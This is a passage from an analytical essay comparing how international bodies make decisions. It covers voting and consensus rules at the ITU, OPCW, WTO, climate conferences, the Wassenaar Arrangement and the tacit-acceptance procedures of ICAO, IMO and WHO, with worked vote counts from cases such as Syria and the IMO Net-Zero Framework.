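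This greatly reduced the value of the majority's victory, because the regulations deal with traffic between countries and the new text applies only where both have accepted it. The 144 delegations make 10,296 possible pairs of countries. Even if all 89 signatories ratified the new text, it would apply to only 3,916 of these pairs, or 38 per cent.

The usual two-thirds rule would not have prevented this, because the 77 yes votes were 70 per cent of the 110 yes and no votes. The rule for amending the ITU Constitution would have prevented it, by requiring 96 yes votes. But with a threshold that high, the conference might have ended with no new treaty.

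It is less clear that voting caused the split, because the votes may only have shown how divided the delegations already were. The American and European governments had set out their conditions before either count, and the disputes over security and spam were still open. If the conference had insisted on consensus, the United States could have kept out the sentence on access, and the African states or Iran could then have refused a treaty without it. Winning a vote in Dubai did not, however, bring the losing governments into the treaty.

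### Doha, November 2026

The argument over the regulations continued for the next 14 years under Resolution 146, the Plenipotentiary Conference's order to review them. The 2022 conference in Bucharest renewed the review, and the Council reconvened an expert group in 2023, according to an ITU report on its work. The group was open to all member states and to the companies and other organisations that take part in the ITU's technical work.

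The ITU's expert group on the International Telecommunication Regulations finished in January 2026 without agreeing on what to do next. Its final report listed three options, according to RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026). Members could suspend the discussion until they reached a consensus on whether to revise the regulations, reconvene the group, or call a new world conference to revise or annul the text.

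The option to suspend would have given each opponent of revision a de facto veto, because a single objection would have kept the subject closed. The written rules did not require consensus to call a conference. Any member can propose one to the Plenipotentiary Conference, which can approve it by simple majority. The 89 signatories of 2012 would have been one short of a majority of the 179 delegations that attended in Doha, and a few abstentions would have put them ahead. Many of those governments may have changed their minds since, but the voting threshold was not the only obstacle for supporters of a new treaty. They also had to consider whether the other side would accept the result. The Internet Society opposed a new conference partly because it might repeat the split of 2012.

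The Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which collect the conference's decisions. That is 88 per cent of those present, compared with 62 per cent of eligible delegations in Dubai. The two figures measure different things, because Dubai produced a revised treaty, while the Internet Society expected no treaty changes in Doha. The 21 delegations that did not sign in Doha did not necessarily reject anything, because under the General Rules only delegates with formal powers from their governments can sign.

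The outcome of the conference's dispute over Resolution 146 is not public. CircleID, a news site about Internet infrastructure, reported that some governments had proposed reopening treaty negotiations and others had wanted to end the review. The ITU did not explain the outcome in its closing announcement, and it restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

The conference agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards for it, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). The ITU already had a mandate on AI from Resolution 214, which the Bucharest conference adopted in 2022. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) divides its AI activities into three areas: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards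 and policy. None of these priorities limits what a government or a company may do with AI, so no state had much reason to block them. Consensus on such tasks is weak evidence of whether states would agree on binding limits.

The ITU said the AI decisions were made by consensus, and the conference chair, Ahmad AlMuslemani, said the same of the strategic decisions as a whole. The only Doha votes mentioned in the headlines in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) are elections. Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, for example, won a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). This evidence suggests that members did not vote on the AI resolutions, but it does not rule out a vote on Resolution 146 or on a point of procedure.

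### One objection or two: how the ITU approves standards

Most of the ITU's technical work happens in study groups, where governments and companies write standards, called Recommendations, for technologies such as video compression and optical networks. Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. A draft takes one of two routes to approval, depending on whether it has policy or regulatory implications.

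The traditional approval process is for texts that do have such implications, for example on numbering or charging. The study group first decides that a draft is mature enough, and the ITU then asks all member states whether the group may consider it for approval at its next meeting. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must agree. At the meeting, approval must be unopposed, so one objecting government stops the text. A government that only has doubts can abstain, or let the text through and have its concerns recorded in a note attached to the standard.

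Other texts go through the alternative approval process, which is faster and covers the great majority of standards. Once a study group consents to a draft, the ITU publishes it for a four-week "last call". If nobody sends a substantive comment, the standard is approved without another meeting. If someone does, experts can revise the text and publish it for a further three weeks, or the study group can take it up at its next meeting. There the text passes unless at least two of the member states present oppose it. Companies can slow a draft down by commenting, but their opposition at that meeting does not count towards the two.

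| Route | Type of text | Objecting governments needed to stop it at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional approval process | Policy or regulatory implications | 1 |
| Alternative approval process | Purely technical | 2 |

A government that is alone in opposing a technical standard has to find an ally to block it, but it could block a text with regulatory implications by itself. This gives it a reason to argue that a standard has such implications, and it could make that argument about some AI standards. A format for exchanging data between AI systems looks technical, but a method for identifying people in video touches on policing and privacy.

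Neither route uses a majority vote, even though the standards are voluntary. This is an exception, since states usually accept looser voting rules for less binding decisions. One explanation is that a voluntary standard is useful only if manufacturers and network operators in many countries adopt it, so a standard that several large countries reject may fail in the market even if it wins a vote.

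### A day's delay, then two thirds

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty under which the OPCW works, leaves less to custom. Its Article VIII gives each of the 193 members one vote in the Conference of the States Parties. The Conference should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If it cannot, the chair must put off any vote for 24 hours, seek agreement in that time, and report back before the period ends. If there is still no consensus, the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting.

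Questions of procedure need only a simple majority. If members disagree about whether a question is one of procedure or substance, the treaty treats it as substance unless the Conference decides otherwise by the majority required for matters of substance. This prevents a simple majority from deciding a substantive matter by calling it procedural.

The ITU has no such waiting period. In Dubai, Iran's request led to a vote the same evening, and delegates did not know during the show of name plates that a decision was coming. A day's notice would have warned delegations of the vote and given them time to consult their capitals and look for a compromise, though it would not have removed the disagreement about the Internet.

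The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which supervises the organisation between conferences, has a stricter rule. A decision on substance needs votes from two thirds of all members, or 28, so any 14 members can block it by voting no, abstaining or staying away. But under the treaty, challenge inspections go ahead unless enough Council members vote to stop them.

Amending the treaty is harder still, because an amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all members at a special conference and fails if any member votes no. A single state can therefore veto changes to the treaty but not decisions made under it. This difference became important when the organisation dealt with Syria.

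### The votes on Syria

In November 2016 the Executive Council voted 28 to 4, with nine abstentions, to condemn the use of chemical weapons by the Syrian government and by the armed group Islamic State, and to order extra inspections in Syria. Russia, China, Iran and Sudan voted no. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if one supporter had abstained.

A year later Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had been identifying those responsible for the attacks. The OPCW's own inspectors could still establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but they had no mandate to say who had used them. The United Kingdom then asked for a special session of the Conference, a request that needs the support of a third of the members. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify the perpetrators of attacks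 in Syria.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the majority was rewriting the treaty. If the decision had been an amendment, Russia could have stopped it by voting no. Supporters replied that the Conference was only using its existing power to promote compliance with the treaty. Both readings have some basis, because the treaty neither gives the secretariat this task nor forbids it. In practice the majority settled the question by voting. At the regular session in November 2018, opponents also voted against the budget that would pay for the new work, but it passed by 99 to 27.

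The secretariat's new investigation team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organisation.

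| Decision on Syria | Body | Yes | No | Yes votes needed | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemnation and extra inspections, November 2016 | Council | 28 | 4 | 28 of 41 members | 0 |
| Identifying perpetrators, June 2018 | Conference | 82 | 24 | 71 of 106 votes | 11 |
| 90-day deadline, July 2020 | Council | 29 | 3 | 28 of 41 members | 1 |
| Suspension of rights, April 2021 | Conference | 87 | 15 | 68 of 102 votes | 19 |

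Very few Council members voted no, but the margins were thin because each abstention counted against the decision. In the Conference, abstentions did not count, and the suspension depended on that. If all 34 abstainers had voted no, the motion would have needed 91 of 136 votes, four more than it received.

The majority was more effective here than in Dubai because no government had to ratify its decisions. The Conference was instructing its own secretariat and withdrawing rights that existed only inside the organisation, whereas the majority in Dubai needed each government to accept new obligations at home. Russia could refuse to recognise the investigation team's findings, but it could not stop the team from working.

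### The Council's rule applied to the IAEA

The OPCW Council and the IAEA Board are similar in size, and both judge whether states have broken their obligations. In September 2026, 23 Board members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, one fewer than the OPCW Council's rule would have required.

Under the OPCW Conference's rule, the same resolution would have passed easily after a day's wait, because it would have needed only 18 yes votes out of the 26 votes cast for or against.

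Governments might have voted differently under a stricter rule. The sponsors needed only 14 votes and had no pressing reason to win over a twenty-fourth member, while the abstainers knew that abstaining would not protect Iran. If the sponsors had needed 24 votes, they would have focused on the eight abstainers, any one of which could have asked for softer wording in return for its vote. The OPCW Council's decisions of 2016 and 2020 show that sponsors can sometimes get the votes they need under such a rule, though with at most one to spare.

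## Consensus in bodies that do not vote

When members of the OPCW fail to reach consensus, they wait a day and then vote. Some other bodies have no voting rule, or have one that members refuse to use. In these bodies, one objection stops a proposal unless the chair overrules it or the other states pursue the proposal elsewhere.

### The vote that the WTO does not use

The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (WTO) treats a decision as made by consensus if no member present formally objects. If one does, Article IX requires a vote, with one vote per member and a simple majority unless another provision sets a different rule. The written rules resemble the ITU's, but in practice the WTO's 166 members do not vote on disputed questions. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947,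 mentioned only voting. Its members came to decide by consensus anyway, and the WTO treaty made that practice a written rule.

For some WTO decisions, members cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails. When some members make an agreement among themselves, the membership can add it to the WTO's rules "exclusively by consensus". The Dispute Settlement Body, in which all members oversee trade disputes, also decides only by consensus. It appoints the judges who hear appeals, so any member can block an appointment.

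### How one member closed the appeals court

The WTO's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, was designed to have seven members on four-year terms, with three hearing each case. The United States refused to agree to new appointments as terms ran out, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. It now has none, so a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing it.

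On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that the WTO agreements do not contain, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The 132 members make up 80 per cent of the WTO's membership, more than the three quarters needed to waive a member's obligations. But none of the treaty's majority rules applies to these appointments, so the United States alone can keep the Appellate Body closed over this complaint for as long as it chooses.

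The blockade works because judges' terms expire. The United States could empty the Appellate Body just by objecting to each replacement, whereas abolishing it would have required every other member to agree.

### The ministerial conference of March 2026

A trade rule lapsed in much the same way at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Since 1998, members had repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads and streaming. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) says 164 members agreed to extend this moratorium to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension.

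A Brazilian diplomat quoted in AAP's *WTO talks end in deadlock after Brazil blocks deal* said that Brazil preferred to renew the moratorium for two years, as earlier conferences had done, because nobody could predict what e-commerce would look like in four or five. Brazil later offered four years with a review halfway through, but did not win support for that either. Although the dispute was about how long to extend the moratorium and when to review it, the moratorium lapsed for the first time in 28 years.

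Consensus favors whatever outcome follows when members make no decision. A permanent rule stays in force, but a rule or appointment with an expiry date lapses, even if almost all members want to keep it.

The chair's summary, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), lists three decisions that the conference adopted, on small economies, the treatment of developing countries under food safety and product standards, and further talks on fisheries subsidies. Disagreement over digital trade blocked the more important items, according to IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. Ministers sent other texts back to Geneva unadopted, including a plan for reforming the WTO.

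An American official counted silent members as supporters by describing the dispute as Brazil and Turkey against 164 members. Third World Network reported that several small African and South American countries admitted they lacked the influence to block the outcome and had bargained hard to get something in return. These countries have the same right to object as Brazil, but a government that depends on larger countries for trade or aid may not be able to risk using it.

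### Why the rule is hard to change

Any WTO member can also veto a change to the consensus rule. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, describes the obstacles to changing the rule. Two thirds of the members can send an amendment to governments for acceptance, but an amendment to this rule takes effect only if every member accepts it. Three quarters of the members can adopt a binding interpretation of the treaty, but they may not use interpretations to get around the treaty's amendment procedure.

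Australia argues that no amendment is necessary, because voting is already lawful and only habit prevents it. African, Caribbean and Pacific governments reply that about 75 years of constant practice have made consensus the operative rule. The text supports Australia on ordinary decisions. But members that called a vote would set a precedent that others could later use against them, so even frustrated governments have a reason not to call one.

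Other proposals would keep the veto but discourage its use. Argentina wants to require any member that blocks an agreement among other members to give written reasons and prove that a vital national interest is at stake. Switzerland has suggested an understanding that members will not block decisions that neither bind them nor affect their interests. Members were still discussing such ideas in late 2026. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned on 30 November that progress across the WTO's negotiations was too slow, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

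### Cancún, and who decides that consensus exists

The UN climate convention of 1992 has no voting rule for most decisions, because the parties never agreed on one. The convention requires them to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. One version of draft rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed it. Since 1995 every annual conference has applied the draft rules without rule 42. The convention does let three quarters of the parties voting adopt an amendment to its text. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using that power to add a voting rule for ordinary decisions, but the parties did not adopt it.

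The convention doesn't define consensus either, and this mattered at the Cancún conference in December 2010. Delegates had negotiated a package that set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C and created a fund to help developing countries. Bolivia's negotiator, Pablo Solón, formally objected, arguing that the emission cuts on offer would allow far more warming than that. The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto. She said the record would show Bolivia's objection, then brought down her gavel to adopt the package. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case.

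There was no consensus in Cancún under the WTO's definition, because a member present had formally objected. Chairs of other conferences have treated objections differently.

| Conference | Who objected | What the chair did |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, Copenhagen, 2009 | Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others | Had the conference only "take note" of the text |
| Climate, Cancún, 2010 | Bolivia | Declared the text adopted |
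| Climate, Doha, 2012 | Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine | Declared the text adopted |
| Arms Trade Treaty, New York, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria | Declared that there was no consensus |

At the arms conference, Mexico's delegation argued that the United Nations had no fixed definition of consensus and urged the president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, to do what Espinosa had done. Russia protested, and Woolcott did not adopt the text. The number of objectors can't explain the different outcomes, since three states objected in both Doha and New York.

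The chair decides first whether consensus exists, but the ruling stands only if the other delegations tolerate it. Under the climate convention's draft rules, a delegation can appeal against a chair's ruling on a point of order, and a simple majority settles the appeal. Espinosa was unlikely to lose such an appeal, because the delegates had applauded her text and only Bolivia objected. Woolcott faced opposition from the three objectors and also from a permanent member of the Security Council.

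A state that is overruled at one meeting still has the right to object at every later one, and can use it to hold up other work. At the Doha climate conference, the chair overruled an objection from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. Six months later, in June 2013, the three states demanded a discussion of how the climate conferences take decisions, and refused to approve the agenda of one of the convention's two standing negotiating bodies. That body did no formal work during its two-week session.

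### Export controls and Russia's objections

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on control lists, which each government applies through its own export laws. The group takes all decisions by consensus. Because the lists need updating as technology changes, one member can leave them outdated by objecting to additions.

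*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, reports accusations that Russia has undermined the Wassenaar Arrangement by blocking updates to its control lists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also found that a Russian veto had stopped several additions, although members still agreed on small updates.

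Russia has a motive to oppose additions to the control lists. According to SIPRI, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies drew on the lists to decide which dual-use goods to deny it. Any new item on the lists could therefore become another that Russia can't buy.

Other members cannot easily remove Russia because the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and Russia would not agree to its own removal, according to an analysis that WorldECR (2024) summarizes. Russia also holds up new members, such as Montenegro. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document that says the country has met all the conditions for joining.

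Like-minded governments have responded by adopting matching controls under their own laws. In September 2024, for example, the United States placed controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* calls this approach "Wassenaar minus one". Although Russia can block agreement on a common list, the approach is fairly easy to carry out because the Wassenaar Arrangement has never prevented governments from controlling more than its lists contain.

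The common list was still useful to companies, which could expect similar rules in every member state. The Confederation of Finnish Industries, quoted by CSIS, complained that the difficulty of adding items to the list had led to more "unilateral, non-harmonized decisions". Governments that coordinate informally may choose different technical thresholds or introduce them at different times, so exporters then have to follow several sets of rules.

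### Moving the text to the General Assembly

States can also take a blocked text to a body that votes. In August 1996 India refused to accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. India objected that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by any date and that it could not enter into force without India's ratification. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

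Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty took the same route in 2013.

| Treaty | Blocked by | General Assembly vote | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | India | 158 to 3, 5 abstentions | No |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea, Syria | 154 to 3, 23 abstentions | Since December 2014 |

The test ban has not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including India. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and got it in less than two years. It binds only the states that join, however, and Russia and India, both large arms traders, abstained in the 2013 General Assembly vote and have stayed out. The Assembly adopted both texts as the negotiators had left them, so supporters could not revisit the compromises they had made to win over everyone.

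This route works only for a finished treaty that governments can join one by one. The General Assembly cannot appoint WTO judges or add items to the Wassenaar lists.

### An agreement among the willing

A group of states can also agree on rules that apply only among themselves. After the Yaoundé conference, 23 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Mexico, promised not to charge each other duties on e-commerce, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026).

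A larger group has negotiated a full agreement on electronic commerce. The group asked the WTO's General Council in February and December 2025 to add the agreement to the WTO's rules, but the Council did not reach consensus either time. In Yaoundé, 66 members, accounting for about 70 per cent of world trade, announced they would bring the agreement into effect among themselves in the meantime. They still wanted WTO staff to support it and the WTO's Director-General to act as depositary, the official who receives governments' ratifications.

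This started a new dispute. At a meeting in July, India asked on what institutional basis the interim arrangements operated without consensus. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance of the agreement but complained that participants had not consulted the other members about using WTO institutions, according to *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal*, a 2026 post on the Trade β Blog. By October the group had 67 participants, and the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as depositary, but the European Union disagreed (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*, 2026).

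The group loses the WTO's enforcement system. Naidu explains that an agreement outside the WTO's rules creates no WTO rights or obligations, and that extending the dispute procedures to it would require consensus. Governments may also become less willing to negotiate over time. IDOS's *After Yaoundé* (2026) asks why they would invest in a system that "cannot absorb its own outcomes".

### A parallel appeals court

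Some WTO members created a substitute for the Appellate Body in 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They promise to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. They did not need American consent because the WTO's dispute rules already allow two members to agree on arbitration. Colombia and the European Union used the arrangement in 2022 in a dispute over frozen fries.

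The arrangement does not cover disputes with members that have stayed outside it, including the United States, whose objections made a substitute court necessary. In November 2026 Brazil, which belongs to the arrangement, asked for a panel to rule on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent. If Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the arrangement cannot prevent this.

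### The case for consensus

Every member proposal that Naidu reviewed, including those that would weaken consensus, describes it as fundamental to the WTO. The African Group, the least developed countries and India defend it most firmly. They have a strong argument, because the WTO's obligations are unusually hard to escape. A government that wins a case can gain the right to impose trade sanctions on the loser. If a majority could create new obligations of this kind, a government joining the WTO would be accepting rules it had not yet seen. Many governments might not join on those terms, and others might leave after losing an important vote.

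Consensus also makes the majority negotiate with states it could otherwise ignore. In Yaoundé, the United States, Paraguay, India, Bangladesh and Pakistan nearly blocked the reform plan. They became willing to accept it after the Norwegian minister leading the talks rewrote the text to include their changes, according to participants who spoke to Third World Network. In a body that votes, the other members could have passed the original text without these five.

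Governments also have more reason to carry out a decision they accepted than one others imposed. The ITU's conference in Dubai supports this, since the outvoted governments did not sign the treaty. Cancún is only weak evidence against it, because Bolivia stayed in the climate convention after being overruled but the package required little of it.

Much of this argument, however, supports a narrower right, that of a state not to be bound without its consent. India kept that right after the General Assembly voted on the test ban, and did not sign. Consensus in Geneva had also let India stop other states from adopting a treaty for themselves. The same distinction applies to the two WTO disputes over electronic commerce. Brazil had a good claim to a say over the moratorium, because it would have applied to Brazil. India's claim to block the e-commerce agreement is weaker, because under the WTO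 treaty such agreements create no obligations for members that have not accepted them.

India replies that the agreement could set a precedent with "fundamental ramifications" for how the WTO works. The worry is reasonable, since large traders could write rules among themselves that others would later find hard to refuse. But safeguards could deal with it without a veto, and India has since circulated a paper on safeguards for such agreements.

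States also sometimes fail to carry out what they have accepted. The United States accepted the WTO's dispute rules when it joined, and Colombia's group points out that those rules oblige members to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body as they arise. The consensus rule now lets the United States block the appointments without leaving the organisation. Russia helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement and has stayed in it while holding up its main work. Founding members agreed to both systems by consensus, but that did not keep the United States and Russia cooperating once their interests changed.

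The case for consensus is therefore strongest for decisions that would impose new obligations on every member, and weaker for those that only keep an existing institution running or bind only volunteers. One of Australia's proposals for the WTO would draw a similar line. Members could still formally object to fundamental decisions, but procedural and administrative decisions would pass unless an important part of the interests concerned showed sustained opposition. Someone would then have to judge which objectors were important enough to block a decision, as Espinosa did when she overruled Bolivia.

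## Decisions that take effect unless enough states object

Governments already make many rules for aircraft, ships and disease outbreaks in much the way Australia proposes for the WTO's procedural decisions. Under this method, called tacit acceptance, supporters need enough votes to adopt a rule, which then takes effect unless enough states object.

The default matters because many governments never respond. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties, of which 40 want an amendment, 10 oppose it and 50 do nothing. The amendment fails if it needs 67 acceptances, but enters into force if 34 objections are needed to stop it. The enlargement of the IAEA Board has stalled because members that don't respond count against it. If it took effect unless a third of the agency's 180 members objected, opponents would need about 60 objections to block it.

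The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to tacit acceptance after a similar failure. According to IMO's *Conventions*, members amended the 1960 treaty on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. So in 1974 members wrote a new treaty that included them all. Under tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

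### Rules for aircraft, ships and outbreaks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IMO and the World Health Organization (WHO) all treat silence as consent, but they give objectors different powers. The IMO row covers the air pollution rules in MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. *MEPC 84* (2026), a report by the marine fuel news service ENGINE, says 108 states have ratified those rules.

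| Rules | Who adopts them | Time to object | Objections that stop a rule for everyone | What a lone objector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO standards | Council, by 24 of 36 members | At least 3 months | 97 of 193 members | Notify a difference |
| MARPOL air pollution rules | Two thirds of parties present and voting | At least 10 months | 36 of 108 parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Declare that it does not accept |
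| WHO health regulations | Health Assembly, by simple majority | 10 months | No number is enough | Reject or enter a reservation |

ICAO's standards cover matters such as pilot licences, runway markings and air traffic control. A member state, the secretariat or an expert panel can propose a standard. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts, reviews the proposal and asks every member state for comments. The Council can then adopt the standard if two thirds of its members vote for it. Member states have at least three months to register disapproval, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove, which has never happened.

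A state that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, within 60 days of adoption if the standard is an amendment. American weather reports, for example, give visibility in miles instead of metres. That difference does the United States little harm, but other governments may refuse to admit aircraft or pilots from a state that falls below the safety standards. States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. The votes of 24 governments are therefore enough to set those rules, and opponents need four times as many governments to stop them.

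Opponents have a better chance of blocking an amendment under MARPOL. Under Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), as published by acts.co.za, any party can propose an amendment, which the IMO must circulate at least six months before considering it. The Marine Environment Protection Committee, where IMO members negotiate pollution rules, can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The committee then sets a deadline for objections, at least ten months away. The amendment fails if one third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.

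If neither group objects in time, the amendment enters into force six months after the deadline, so the process takes at least 16 months from adoption. It binds every party except those that have declared that they do not accept it or must first expressly approve it. Most amendments attract little opposition. The University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Appendix to Annex V* records an amendment on garbage from ships that entered into force on 1 August 2005 with no objections.

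The tonnage rule gives a few small states unusual power because shipowners can register their vessels in countries where they do little other business. Liberia and Panama together register roughly a third of the world's tonnage. To stop an amendment, they would need the support of only a handful of other states with large registries, together holding another sixth.

The WHO's amendment procedure goes furthest in protecting both the states that object and those that don't. Any party to the International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to outbreaks, can propose an amendment, as can the WHO's Director-General. All parties receive the text at least four months before the Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, considers it. After adoption, each government has ten months to reject the amendment or enter a reservation to part of it. Two months after that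 deadline, the amendment binds all the other parties, however many have rejected it.

The United States used this right on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, to reject amendments that the Health Assembly had adopted by consensus in June 2024. The amendments created a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency" and committed governments to fairer access to medical products. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who issued the rejection, argued that the amendments would give the WHO too much influence over American health policy. The WHO replied that governments would keep full control of their own health measures. The United States had already announced that it would leave the WHO, but it said the amendments would have bound it anyway if it had not rejected them. Italy also rejected the amendments.

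The amendments entered into force for most other parties on 19 September 2025. In a body like the WTO, the American objection would have blocked them for everyone. Still, an alert system works less well when a large country with many international flights opts out and follows older rules.

An opt-out satisfies a government that only wants to avoid being bound, but it does less for one that the rule will affect anyway. MARPOL requires port authorities to treat ships from non-parties no better than ships from parties, and a state that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. An American ship calling at Rotterdam could therefore have to comply with a rule that the United States declined. American importers would also pay higher freight charges on foreign ships that follow the rule. Such a government has a reason to stop the rule for everyone, as the United States tried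 to do with the IMO's plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions.

### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

IMO members agreed in 2023 to cut shipping emissions to net zero by or around 2050. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, describe the plan for doing this, the Net-Zero Framework, which would amend MARPOL's air pollution rules. It covers large ships, which produce 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, and sets two standards for how clean their fuel must be, both of which tighten every year. Ships that miss the stricter standard would pay into an IMO fund, and ships that miss both would pay more. The fund would reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries with the costs.

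The United States objected most to the fund. President Trump has said there will be "no global taxes" while he is in office, and Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States opposes taxes that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. The direct cost would be about $15 per American a year by 2030.

In April 2025, American diplomats walked out of the talks and threatened "reciprocal measures" against countries that backed the framework. The committee still approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Approval only sent the text to governments before a second vote, on adoption, which would require a two-thirds majority. Supporters cast 80 per cent of the yes and no votes in April, but if every abstainer had voted no, their share would have fallen to 61 per cent, short of two thirds. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by an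 association of shipowners, called the April support "less than impressive".

The committee met again in London from 14 to 17 October 2025 to adopt the framework. The law firm Goldberg Segalla reports that the United States had warned the framework's supporters that they could face tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies. According to DieselNet, Trump wrote that week that the United States would "not adhere to it in any way".

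Opponents also objected to tacit acceptance itself. Article 16 lets the committee decide, when it adopts an amendment, that governments must accept it explicitly. The framework would then have needed acceptances from two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's tonnage. The *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, reports that a group drafting the legal text kept both tacit and explicit acceptance as options.

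| Procedure | What happens if governments do nothing | How many of the 108 parties can stop the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | It enters into force | 36, by objecting before the deadline |
| Explicit acceptance | It never enters into force | 37, by doing nothing |

Stopping the framework takes almost the same number of governments under either procedure, but they have to do very different things. Under tacit acceptance, the United States would have had to persuade 36 governments, or enough governments with large registries, to object formally. If explicit acceptance had been required, 37 governments could have stopped the framework and avoided American tariffs by doing nothing. A government could even have voted for the framework in London to please its supporters and then never accepted it.

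The change would also have disrupted the timetable. BIMCO explains that the draft set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to begin on 1 January 2028. If states had been slow to accept the amendment, some obligations might have started before it entered into force, and it was unclear whether they would then apply retroactively.

The opponents' argument about consent was reasonable, because governments agreed to tacit acceptance mainly so that technical rules could keep up with shipping technology, not to create a fund that collects large sums from shipowners. Several states had said that MARPOL was the wrong treaty for such a fund. But the IMO's legal staff had advised that the parties could use MARPOL for this purpose. Article 16 also already lets any party insist on its own express approval, so a government that wanted its legislature to decide could have used that right without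 changing the procedure for everyone else.

Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships, reported that the challenge to tacit acceptance "crystallised the divide" between delegations. The committee never voted on the challenge. BIMCO says it was close to doing so when Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning instead. Offshore Energy says Singapore made the original motion for delay.

The motion to adjourn for a year needed only a simple majority. It passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) by CIMAC, an association of engine makers and users. If four of the 57 had voted against it, the vote would have been tied. China and India voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, although all four had supported the framework in April.

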